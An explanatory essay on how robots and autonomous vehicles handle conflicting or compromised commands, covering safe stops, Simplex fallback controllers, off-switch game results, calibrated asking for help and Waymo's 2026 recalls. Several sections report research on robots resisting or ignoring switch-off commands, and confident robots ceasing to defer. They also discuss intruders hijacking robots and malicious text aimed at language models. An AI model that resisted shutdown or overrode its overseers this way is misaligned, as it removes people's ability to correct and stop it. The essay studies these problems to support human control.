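A spacecraft goes into safe standby when its onboard fault protection detects a serious problem. The fault protection abandons the planned list of commands, switches off the scientific instruments and, on many craft, changes over to a backup computer. The craft then finds the Sun, usually with simple light sensors, and turns its solar panels towards it if it has them. Heaters keep the fuel lines and electronics above their minimum temperatures. The radio transmits slowly, often through a wide-beam antenna that doesn't need exact pointing, and the craft waits for instructions. Attitude control,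 which turns the craft and holds it steady, has to stay on because power, temperature and radio contact all depend on it.

NASA's New Horizons probe went into safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it passed Pluto. Its main computer had become overloaded while compressing stored data and writing the commands for the flyby into memory at the same time. The probe switched to its backup computer, and controllers regained contact after about 80 minutes. NASA found no faulty hardware or software, only a timing flaw in the sequence of commands, so the conflict was between two legitimate orders. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, so nobody on Earth could have resolved the conflict in time, but in safe mode the probe could wait. It resumed work on 7 July.

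For the flyby, the mission's engineers instead planned for the probe to restart after a fault and rejoin its timetable without waiting for instructions from Earth, because a single exchange would have used up the hours of closest approach. Waiting in safe mode is attractive when little will change in the meantime, which is true for most of a cruise between planets but rarely in traffic.

### A walking robot has to find its balance first

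Like the spacecraft, a legged robot has to keep controlling its attitude, but it has a fraction of a second to get this right, often with people around it.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), a survey of attacks on remotely operated four-legged robots, rates recovery as trivial for a wheeled robot, which is stable without any control and can stop in place. A quadruped corrects its balance between 100 and 1,000 times a second and needs a sequence of active movements to recover. Corrupted sensor data can destabilise it in less than 50 ms. A 50 kg robot moving at 3 m/s carries 225 J of energy, about as much as a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 m, and enough to injure someone severely.

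Sabouri argues that even a brief communications interruption is a safety matter when a quadruped is making a demanding movement. In Sabouri's example, a 50 ms delay on a staircase can make the robot miss the moment when a swinging leg should take its weight. This probably applies only where foot placement or balance depends on the link, since the survey also lists 50 to 200 ms as an acceptable delay for ordinary handheld control. A designer can avoid most of the danger by running the balance program on the robot. The evidence is also thin, as Sabouri graded only 15 sources as peer-reviewed work validated on quadrupeds, against 74 from other kinds of machine.

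The mechanical reason why an abrupt stop can topple a walking robot is easier to establish. The robot's body keeps moving forward when its feet stop. In a simple model that treats the body as a single mass at constant height, the robot can come to rest only if it has support at a distance

x = v·√(h/g)

ahead of its centre of mass, where v is its forward speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is 9.81 m/s². Roboticists call this place the capture point. For a quadruped with its centre of mass at 0.5 m, the distance is 0.23 m at 1 m/s and 0.68 m at 3 m/s. If its front feet are 0.3 m ahead of its centre of mass, it can stop without another step only below about 1.3 m/s. A humanoid with its centre of mass at 0.9 m and its toes 0.15 m ahead has a limit of about 0.5 m/s, which is a slow walk. Above these speeds the robot has to take at least one more step in order to stop, and locking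 its legs throws it forwards.

Real limits are often lower. A trotting quadruped stands on only two diagonal feet much of the time, so it has almost no support area until the other two land.

A controlled stop therefore keeps the balance program running. The robot slows over the next few steps, puts all its feet on the ground, lowers its body to the floor, and only then cuts power to the motors. On a staircase, it has to reach a landing before it can lie down. Boston Dynamics' software for its Spot quadruped offers both kinds of stop. One level cuts motor power at once and drops the robot, and another has it settle on the ground first. This is the same choice as between stop categories 0 and 1, except that a fall is much more likely with category 0.

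Safety standards do not yet fully cover robots that must actively balance to stay upright. IEEE (2025) found that most existing robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still. According to BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes actively balanced robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, doesn't apply in industry. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* adds that falling and recovering balance are hazards that fenced robot cells and driverless trucks don't present.

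In June 2026, ISO listed ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, as a committee draft under review. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the working group, reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests publication around the middle of 2028. The standard will apply only in industrial settings, so it would not cover a walking robot in a hospital.

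### The fallback controller and its switching rule

Each of these designs needs a way to carry out the manoeuvre even if the main software is at fault. Usually, a fallback controller does this, and it can do little except bring the machine to safety.

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s to let engineers upgrade the control software of a running machine without first proving the new version correct. Simplex has a main controller that performs well but that nobody has fully verified, a fallback controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which pairs a sophisticated flight controller with a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

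The difficult part is deciding when to switch. If the monitor waits until the machine is in danger, the fallback may no longer be able to help. Call R the set of all states from which the fallback can still reach safety without breaking a safety limit on the way. The monitor looks ahead by one time step and applies this rule:

leave the main controller in charge only if every state the machine could reach in the next step is in R; otherwise switch to the fallback now.

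The delivery cart's braking check is a special case where the fallback is braking and R contains every state with enough room to stop. For the drone, R contains the states with enough battery to return and keep the reserve, so the fallback takes over at 180 s.

A car's set of reachable stopping places shrinks as it drives. Suppose it is travelling at 100 km/h and the shoulder ends at a bridge ahead. The fallback needs 111 m to move onto the shoulder, which takes 4 s, and another 96 m to brake at 4 m/s². If the monitor takes a second to react, the car travels a further 28 m. The switch to the fallback must therefore begin at least 235 m before the bridge. If it begins later, the car can only stop in its lane, unless it can drive on to the next stretch of shoulder.

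For machines that engineers can describe with linear equations, there is a standard way to find a usable part of R. Write x for the list of numbers that describe the machine's state, measured from the position in which it should come to rest. The engineers look for a matrix P that defines a single number,

V(x) = xᵀPx

which grows as the machine gets further from rest. They choose P so that V always falls while the fallback is in control, and so that no state with V ≤ 1 breaks a safety limit. If the fallback takes over inside this region, the machine therefore stays inside it. The monitor only has to watch V and switch before it could reach 1. The region is usually smaller than the true R, so the monitor will sometimes interrupt a main controller that was doing nothing dangerous.

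Robots with learned controllers need this more than most, because nobody can verify a large neural network line by line. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (Cai, Mao, Sha et al., 2025) applies the Simplex pattern to a four-legged robot that keeps learning while it walks. A neural network controls the robot in normal operation. When the robot gets close to its safety limits, a simpler controller takes over, using a physical model that the software keeps updating. The network also trains on the backup controller's corrections. The tests used a simulated Unitree Go2, so it is less clear how well the approach would work on a real robot with worn joints or on wet floors.

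*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) covers how to stop a two-legged robot in the middle of an activity. A humanoid has too many joints for anyone to calculate R exactly, so the robot relies on a learned estimate of whether it can still come to rest on its feet. This extends the rule to postures that the matrix method can't handle, but without the guarantee, because the estimate can be wrong in postures unlike those it was trained on.

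### When the fallback depends on the compromised part

A machine-safety engineer would object that moving to a safer state first lets a possibly hijacked robot keep moving. A category 0 stop needs no software, whereas a car that pulls over relies on its cameras, map and steering, any of which the intruder may control. If the cameras show a road shoulder where there is actually a pavement full of people, pulling over is more dangerous than stopping in the lane.

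The objection holds even without an intruder. In June 1998 SOHO, a solar observatory run by ESA and NASA, went into its emergency mode for turning back towards the Sun. The mode used a gyroscope to measure the craft's roll, but that gyroscope wasn't spinning because of an error in a command script. The mode worked as designed, but the false measurement made it fire the thrusters to correct a roll that didn't exist, and the craft began to spin. The controllers then misread the data, switched off a gyroscope that was working, and lost contact with SOHO for more than a month.

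Defenders of the manoeuvre reply that the fallback should share as little as possible with the main system. In 2009, Stanley Bak and colleagues moved the fallback and monitor of a Simplex design onto separate hardware, so that an operating system crash on the main computer couldn't disable them. To withstand an intruder, the fallback also needs its own sensors and a program that nobody can change over the network. Otherwise, malicious code in a shared lidar unit, like the code in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, would mislead both controllers.

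This answers much of the objection, but it limits what the fallback can do. A small, thoroughly tested program with one camera and a radar can follow a lane for nine seconds. Finding a gap in traffic and a clear shoulder takes much the same kind of perception software that made the main system hard to verify. A reasonable design would let the main system drive to the shoulder when the only problem is, for example, bad weather, and use the separate fallback to stop in the lane when the main system itself is in doubt. The car would then stop in a worse place when the problem is an intruder, or a false alarm about one.

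The switching rule also has two gaps when the problem is an intruder rather than a bug. First, it reacts only to physical danger. If someone drives a stolen robot carefully, the robot stays within R and the monitor does not switch controllers, so a suspicious login needs a separate trigger. Second, Simplex normally returns control to the main controller once the machine has recovered. That is sensible after a software glitch, but it would give an intruder another try. After a suspected compromise, the fallback should keep control until someone has checked the main system.

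The hospital robot's fallback can be very simple. Suppose the unexplained login occurs while the cart is blocking a ward door. A separate controller with a bumper switch and a short-range distance sensor could roll the cart one metre to the wall at 0.25 m/s, which takes about four seconds. At that speed, the cart can stop within 7 cm. If anything is in the way, it brakes and stays where it is.

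## Handing the decision to a human

Once the hospital cart has rolled to the wall, it can wait there safely, but it still has one drawer of medicine and two wards to take it to. Better sensors wouldn't help much with that choice, because a camera can show that the corridor to Ward B is clear, but not that the patient on Ward B can wait an hour and the patient on Ward A can't. A nurse or pharmacist may know this, or can find out by phone. Unlike the cart, they also have the authority to make one ward wait.

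The main argument for escalation is that many conflicts between orders depend on what people want, and asking them is often the quickest way to find out. A person can sometimes clear up a suspected intrusion just as quickly. For example, a technician who has just installed an update can explain the strange login.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a robot does better by leaving a decision to a person. They were worried that a robot might disable its own off switch, since it can't finish its task once it is off. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the model applies to any machine that can defer to a person.

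The robot is considering some action. Call U the value of that action to the human. The robot wants U to be high but is unsure what it is, while the human knows. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It can act without asking, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

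Suppose the cart is considering going to Ward B. It puts the probability that this is right at 0.6, in which case the trip is worth +10. With probability 0.4 it is a mistake worth −20, because a patient on Ward A misses an urgent dose. The expected values are

act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2  
switch off: 0  
ask: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

Asking is the best option because a human who knows the answer approves the trip when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the better of the other two options, and is strictly better whenever U might be either positive or negative.

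The advantage of asking equals the expected gain from the good cases (here 6) or the expected loss from the bad ones (here 8), whichever is smaller. A robot that is nearly certain therefore gains little by asking. If the cart were 99% sure that Ward B was right, the expected gain would be 9.9 and the expected loss 0.2, so asking would improve on acting by only 0.2.

### When the human makes mistakes

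The proof needs a human who chooses well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which would be irresponsible to fit with a big red off switch within the child's reach. Adults make mistakes too, and Wängberg and colleagues extended the calculation to cover any rate of error. If the operator chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the right answer is yes or no, asking is worth

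0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 20 = 6 − 14e

This is better than switching off as long as e is below 3/7, or about 43%, so an operator who got a third of these decisions wrong would still be worth asking. An impostor who always gave the wrong answer would bring the value down to −8, which is worse than acting without asking.

The operator's two kinds of mistake don't do equal damage. If the operator refuses a good trip with probability r and approves a bad one with probability k, asking is worth 6(1 − r) − 8k. An operator who refuses everything makes asking worth 0, the same as switching off. One who approves everything without reading it makes asking worth −2, the same as if the cart had gone ahead without asking.

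The 43% limit also depends on the cart being quite unsure. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers a software assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. It believes the booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure the user would like it. Booking outright is worth 40, and asking a faultless user is worth 40.5. With an error rate of e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so the assistant does better by not asking once e is above about 1.2%. Mishearing "yes" as "no" could produce that error rate, as could a user who isn't honest about what they want.

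Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also looked at people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In this version the human approves the action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly when the robot should then ask. If its belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, asking is at least as good as the alternatives when

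|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

If σ = 10 and β = 2.5, the human approves an action worth −5 about 12% of the time, and the robot should ask whenever an action's expected value is between −20 and 20. If β rises to 10, the human approves the same bad action 38% of the time, and the robot should ask only when the expected value is between −5 and 5.

### Whether a robot should ever overrule the answer

These results can be misread as permission for a confident robot to ignore people. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a result by Milli and others in which a robot that acts on its own estimate of what an unreliable human wants can do better than one that follows the literal instruction. The paper adds that the robot needs a good model of the human to do this.

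Neth objects that designers can't count on the robot having a reason to defer to a person. Much of the off-switch game's appeal was that nobody had to specify human values correctly in advance, because the robot would check with a person. But if people sometimes err, whether the robot checks depends on its starting beliefs, and a robot that is confident and wrong stops checking when it most needs correction. Getting those starting beliefs right is probably as hard as specifying human values.

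Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) had made a similar point about faulty software. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game, in which a robot learns what a person wants by interacting with them.) The first version of an advanced system may well contain errors, so people should be able to redirect it even when some of its code is wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* summarised the remedy as making obedience to a shutdown command depend on something like one small verified module, which is much easier to get right than the robot's whole set of beliefs.

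Machine-safety engineers reached much the same conclusion with the emergency stop. It seems sensible for a physical robot to use the expected-value calculation only to decide whether to ask a person. Once someone with the authority to stop the robot has told it to stop, it shouldn't calculate whether they were right.

### What asking costs

In the original game, asking carries no penalty. In practice the operator has to read the question and think about it, and the robot has to wait. If the penalty for this exceeds that of switching off by c, asking in the cart's example is worth 6 − 14e − c, or 4.6 − c with an operator who errs 10% of the time. If each minute of waiting adds 0.5 to c, the cart should stop waiting for an answer after about nine minutes.

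*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that when messages have a cost, a robot that is certain of what the human wants never defers, however reliable the human is. In the paper's 1,000 simulations with fallible humans and free messages, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The paper compares the single estimate to the output of an ordinary neural network, so a robot run by such a network needs an added measure of its own uncertainty.

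*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes the opposite extreme, a household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug and rinses each plate. It would hardly ever do anything unwanted, but nobody would want to own it. Asking about whole plans would mean fewer questions but more errors, because people are worse at judging long plans than single steps.

They also show that a robot can have a reason to ignore a command to switch off when the game lasts more than one round. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds to play and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the bad one and the human tells it to switch off. A robot that only maximises value would stay on and propose the other action in the next round. Freedman and Gleave's fix is to give the human a third answer, "wait", which means the robot shouldn't take the proposed action but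 should stay on. If the human could have chosen "wait" but tells the robot to switch off, the robot has no reason to think staying on would be better.

Agrawal and colleagues showed that robots that would each defer when alone may not defer as a group. If the value of two robots acting together is the sum of the values of their separate actions, the group defers whenever its members would. That guarantee can fail when the actions interact, as they would if two carts each had a good reason to use the same lift. A hospital that tests its carts one at a time could miss this failure.

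### Deciding when to ask

All these calculations start from a probability, but a robot run by a language model has no reliable one, because such models often give high confidence to wrong answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that measures how reliable a model's confidence is before relying on it. Newer methods still build on KnowNo. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

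It works like this:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses among the five as if answering a multiple-choice question. The probability it gives each letter is its confidence in that option.
3. Beforehand, the engineers have collected a calibration set of 400 scenarios and labelled the correct option in each. For every scenario they record the shortfall, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option.
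4. They choose an acceptable error rate ε and put the shortfalls in order. The one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, becomes the limit q, where N is the number of scenarios.
5. In operation, the robot keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If more than one is left, it asks a person to choose.

For ε = 15% and N = 400, the position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so q is the 341st smallest shortfall. Suppose q is 0.92. The cart then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.08. If its model gives Ward A 0.55, Ward B 0.38 and the other three options a combined 0.07, both wards stay on the list and the cart asks. If the nurse had marked the order as urgent and the model gave Ward B 0.95, the cart would go there without asking. A lower ε makes the list longer and the questions more frequent.

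The correct option is on the list with probability at least 1 − ε even if the model's confidence figures are poor, though poor figures make the lists longer. Ren and colleagues tighten the limit slightly so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular 400 scenarios collected. For tasks with several steps, they score each calibration plan by its least confident step, so that ε applies to the whole task. In simulation and on real robots, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

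The guarantee holds only if the person answers correctly and new situations come from the same mix as the calibration scenarios. An intruder's orders won't come from that mix, and an intruder can write one that leaves the model confident in a single harmful option. The error rate is also an average, so if conflicting orders are rare, a robot could get most of them wrong and still meet an overall error target of 15%. An engineer who wants to rely on the method for command conflicts should therefore calibrate it on a separate set of conflicts.

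*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes KnowNo's rule as a statistical alternative to an uncalibrated confidence threshold. Most later work tries to reduce the number of questions the robot asks. *LBAP* (2024) adds a check that each option is feasible, so the robot doesn't ask about steps it can't perform. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to ask for help less often, and reports substantially fewer requests than with other training methods.

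*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) finds that badly calibrated confidence leads to long lists of options and too many questions. In its method, the robot predicts the outcome of each possible movement and describes it in words, and a model that handles both images and text compares the descriptions. If every movement would put the block in the same hole, the robot doesn't need to ask. The method also adds a third response, learning, for when the robot has understood the order but lacks the skill, since asking "which hole?" won't help a robot that can't insert the block.

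Vision-language-action models are harder to fit into this scheme because they don't produce a list of options. *INSIGHT* (2025) studies ways for them to trigger a request for help. They need this ability because they readily keep moving without a usable instruction.

### What a good request contains

The operator can only decide well if the robot tells them what it knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied a version of the game in which the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. In their example, someone wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its deletion program was written for. Each combination is equally likely, and running the program is worth:

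| | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "shall I run it?" without saying which program it has, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The assistant can raise the average to 1.75 by asking only about the newer program and running the older one without asking. So even a perfectly rational user can be better off when the assistant sometimes doesn't ask.

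The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell the user which program it has. The user would then get all four cases right, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues proved that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. But they also found cases in which passing on only part of it gives the machine reason to defer less often than if nothing were passed on.

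A request should therefore describe the conflict and the evidence behind it, including anything that the operator can't see. It should also explain what the robot is doing in the meantime, when it needs an answer, and what it will do if none comes. The hospital cart might send this:

> Cart 3 has received conflicting orders for one drawer of medicine. The fleet server sent the cart to Ward A at 14:02, and a tablet on Ward B redirected it there at 14:05. An unexplained login appeared in the cart's log at 14:06. The cart is standing by the wall near the lifts with the drawer locked. You can send it to Ward A, Ward B or back to the pharmacy, keep it here, or call the pharmacy if none of these is right. If nobody answers by 14:20, the cart will stay where it is, and the pharmacy should send the medicine by hand.

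The deadline is calculated the same way as the drone's waiting time. If the medicine is due at 14:30, the farther ward is six minutes away, and the hospital wants four minutes in reserve, the cart has to leave by 14:20.

The message has to go to someone who can decide between the two wards, such as the pharmacist on duty. The nurse and the fleet server can each give the cart orders, but neither can decide for the other. Until the login is explained, the message should also bypass the fleet server, since an intruder there could answer it.

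The default needs as much thought as the question. The cart can't tell whether silence means the pharmacist is busy, the message got lost, or someone is blocking the reply. If the cart defaulted to the order that seemed more likely, an intruder could get a forged order carried out by keeping the pharmacist from answering. Staying put with the drawer locked gives the intruder much less, although it still delays the medicine. The cart announces the default in its first message because it may not be able to send another.

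RCAN's *Safety Invariants*, part of a protocol for sending commands to robots, shows where such a request fits among the robot's other checks. The software first checks the sender's credentials, then whether their role permits the order and whether they are sending too many orders. It scans instructions meant for a language model for hidden malicious text. It then blocks or escalates orders in which it has low confidence, and pauses for human authorisation where the rules require it. It logs the order before passing it to the motors. The log entry must include the sender, the time to the millisecond and the outcome, so an operator who is asked to decide can look up where each order came from. However, an intruder with valid credentials passes the early checks and appears in the log under somebody else's name.

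### Remote assistance and remote driving

The person who answers may be far from the robot. They may drive it remotely, steering and braking over the radio link, or give remote assistance, where they answer a question and the robot carries out the answer itself. An operator who asks a stopped automated car to move to a better spot, as the European rules allow, is giving remote assistance.

Remote driving needs a fast connection the whole time. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m during a delay of 0.2 s, so the driver's view of the road is out of date by that distance before they react. A remote assistant can take 20 seconds to answer without causing harm, provided the robot is waiting somewhere safe. One assistant can also look after many robots, as long as they don't all ask for help at once, which is roughly what robotaxis did in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025.

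Remote assistance also gives an intruder less control than remote driving does. Someone who takes over an assistance link can't steer the robot. They can only pick from the answers on offer, and the robot can still check the result. Under RCAN, no remote command may bypass the robot's own safety checks, whatever the sender's role. Even with these checks, a false answer could send the cart to the wrong ward.

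An assistant is not much use, though, to a robot that can't wait. The off-switch game gives a switched-off robot a value of exactly zero and includes no penalty for waiting. Those assumptions are about right for a cart standing by a wall, but a car in a traffic lane or a robot in mid-stride has to reach a safe state before it can wait for an answer. RCAN also requires a robot that loses its network to make a safe stop within one "latency budget", a time limit set in its configuration. But it recommends waiting for two latency budgets without a heartbeat before triggering the stop. The requirement and the recommendation are compatible only if the time limit for stopping starts when the robot detects the loss, and a designer would have to settle this before relying on either.

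A drone can hover while it waits for an answer only as long as its battery allows. The drone with 300 s of battery left could hover for 120 s in still air before it had to fly home, but only 40 s in a 4 m/s headwind. If its operator usually takes a minute to answer, it can ask and wait in still air. In the headwind, it should send the question and start flying home immediately, or land nearby if it has reason to distrust its satellite position. The operator can still answer while it is on the way.

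## Refusing the disputed command and carrying on

Every question the hospital cart sends takes a pharmacist's time, and the cart does nothing useful while it waits. Some roboticists would rather the robot judge each order itself, refuse those it shouldn't obey, and carry on with its other work.

They argue that a halt wastes too much work. Suppose a cart has ten deliveries to make, and each has a 5% chance of running into some disagreement. If the cart refuses only the disputed deliveries, it makes 9.5 of the ten on average. If it halts at the first disagreement until someone restarts it, it makes

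0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 7.6

deliveries on average before it stops. On a round of 30 deliveries, the figures are 28.5 and 14.9.

Refusing only the disputed command assumes that a dispute about one order is no reason to doubt the others. This is usually true of an ordinary command conflict. If a nurse and a scheduler both want the same drawer of medicine, their disagreement gives the robot no reason to doubt an order to deliver bed linen. But the assumption is usually false when commands have been compromised, because an intruder who forged one order could have forged the rest.

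### Conditions for accepting an order

Briggs and Scheutz built their five conditions for accepting an order (know-how, ability, timing, social role and norms) into real robots as a checklist. They describe the work in *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* (Scientific American, 2017). In that article, the norms condition also covers needless damage to the robot itself.

Their examples show why a robot might need the conditions on timing and role. A distracted owner, not realising that a household robot is still in the kitchen, tells it to pour the olive oil, and it pours the oil onto a hot stove. A prankster in a park sends a care robot to buy him a pizza while the elderly woman it looks after is asleep on a bench. The robot knows how to do both tasks and is able to do them, but the first order comes at the wrong moment and the second comes from someone the robot has no duty to obey.

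A checklist also lets the robot give a specific reason for refusing, which helps the person decide what to do next. They can teach the robot if it doesn't know how to do the task, or wait if it is busy.

Briggs and Scheutz tried the checklist on a NAO, a humanoid about 58 cm tall, standing on a table. It sat down and stood up when told to. When a person told it to walk forward near the edge, it refused because its sonar detected no support ahead. The person promised to catch it and repeated the order, and the robot walked off the edge into their arms.

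Briggs and Scheutz acknowledge that someone could have tricked the robot into a damaging fall. The robot was vulnerable because it dropped a safety objection in response to a promise it could not check. A better rule would let a person overrule a safety objection only with evidence the robot can verify, or with authority that doesn't depend on what the person says about themselves.

A second experiment tested how people respond to a refusal. Participants had to order a NAO robot to knock down three towers of cans, one of which it had just built and said it was proud of. In one group the robot obeyed every order, and every participant had it knock down the tower it had built. In the other group it protested, eventually kneeling and making a sobbing noise, and 12 of 23 participants left that tower standing.

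A robot's protest can change people's minds even when it contains no useful information. This is a reason to keep refusals factual. It also means that an intruder who controls what a robot says might be able to talk an operator out of a good order.

### Ranking by source, safety and recency

The five conditions apply to one order at a time, and both orders given to the hospital cart could meet them. When two acceptable orders conflict, refusing one often means obeying the other, so the robot needs a way to rank them.

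A robot could rank conflicting commands by source, giving each sender a fixed place in a hierarchy. It could instead rank them by safety, comparing what the commands would do no matter who sent them. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics work partly like this, since a robot must obey people unless doing so would harm someone. Or the robot could obey the latest command, on the assumption that someone who changes a plan knows something new.

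The three rankings can give three different answers for the cart. The fleet server sent it to Ward A at 14:02, and a nurse's tablet redirected it to Ward B at 14:05. Suppose the hospital ranks the server above the tablets because the pharmacy sets the server's schedule.

| Ranking | What the cart does | How an intruder could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Goes to Ward A | Take over the server |
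| Recency | Goes to Ward B | Send the last order |
| Safety | Returns to the pharmacy with the drawer locked | Invent a danger on the ward |

The safety ranking places returning to the pharmacy above both destinations because a drawer on the wrong ward could lead to a patient getting the wrong medicine, while the pharmacy can send a returned drawer out again. But if a patient on Ward A needs a dose urgently, returning to the pharmacy may do the most harm. The cart can rank its options by safety only if somebody has told it how urgent the medicine is.

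Which order is newer can also depend on whether the robot compares the times they were sent or the times they arrived. If the cart was in a lift without a signal, the server's 14:02 order to Ward A might not have arrived until 14:06, which would make it the newer order by time of arrival. A robot that goes by the time of sending avoids this problem but has to rely on the sender's clock.

A robot could reasonably rank conflicting orders by safety first, then by source, and use recency only to choose between orders from the same sender. This would settle most routine conflicts, but it wouldn't help if an intruder controlled the highest-ranked source and sent orders that looked harmless.

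### Robotaxis and police officers

Drivers learn to rank instructions by source, with a police officer's hand signal overriding a traffic light. In November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed two recalls that show how hard it is to build such a ranking into software. One concerned junctions where people direct traffic by hand, and the other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo confirmed both recalls to Engadget and described them as voluntary (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

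*Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the filings on the car site AutoSpies, describes the crash behind the first recall. On 8 May, an officer signalled a robotaxi to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, confirms the outline and adds that Waymo completed a software update on 6 November.

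The car apparently ranked the officer's order correctly, since it stopped, but it seems to have treated the order as over once it could no longer see the officer. A ranking therefore also needs a rule for how long each order lasts. An order to stop should probably remain in force until someone with the same authority cancels it. If nobody does, the car should request remote assistance, because the officer may have left.

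Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a Waymo filing published by the US road safety regulator, says that the company's cars sometimes stopped for a bus, then set off again before it had turned off its flashing red lights or folded in its stop arm. The filing also mentions features meant to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, and these may have overridden the rule to stay stopped. Waymo changed the software, but Reuters reported that most of the violations under investigation happened after the company said it had deployed the fix.

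In the closed-lane incidents, the orders were not addressed to any particular car. The Associated Press, in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reported that three robotaxis drove into a construction zone on 5 November and that another tried the next day to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. That robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody overtakes, usually to clear the road ahead for a crew or an accident. Drivers have to infer the order from the patrol car's movements.

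California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway trips in its other markets, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It filed the recalls on 19 November.

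Rivers, citing the recall documents, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Each recall appears to cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had no software fix for the closed lanes yet, so it banned the cars from freeways altogether instead of relying on their judgement. The cars kept working on city streets.

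An earlier filing suggests that faulty ranking contributed to the freeway problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 2 July, attributes similar incidents to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car that swerves into a closed lane to avoid debris ranks its options by safety but gives too little weight to the people who may be working there.

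These incidents suggest that unusual orders are a weak point even for a company with thousands of cars on the road, though they don't show that the cars are more dangerous overall than human drivers. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers. No attack has been reported in any of the incidents, but an attacker might exploit the same weakness. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer.

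### Emergency instructions in California

California has dealt with part of this problem by sending some emergency instructions to the company instead of the car. Under the state's automated vehicle rules adopted on 28 April 2026, companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can issue electronic geofencing directives to clear driverless vehicles from an area (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

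A company that receives such a directive has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave and avoid the area, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. Companies also need a plan that tells first responders how to deal with a vehicle and remove it from the road. The emergency response rules came into force on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" since the same date, according to Covington.

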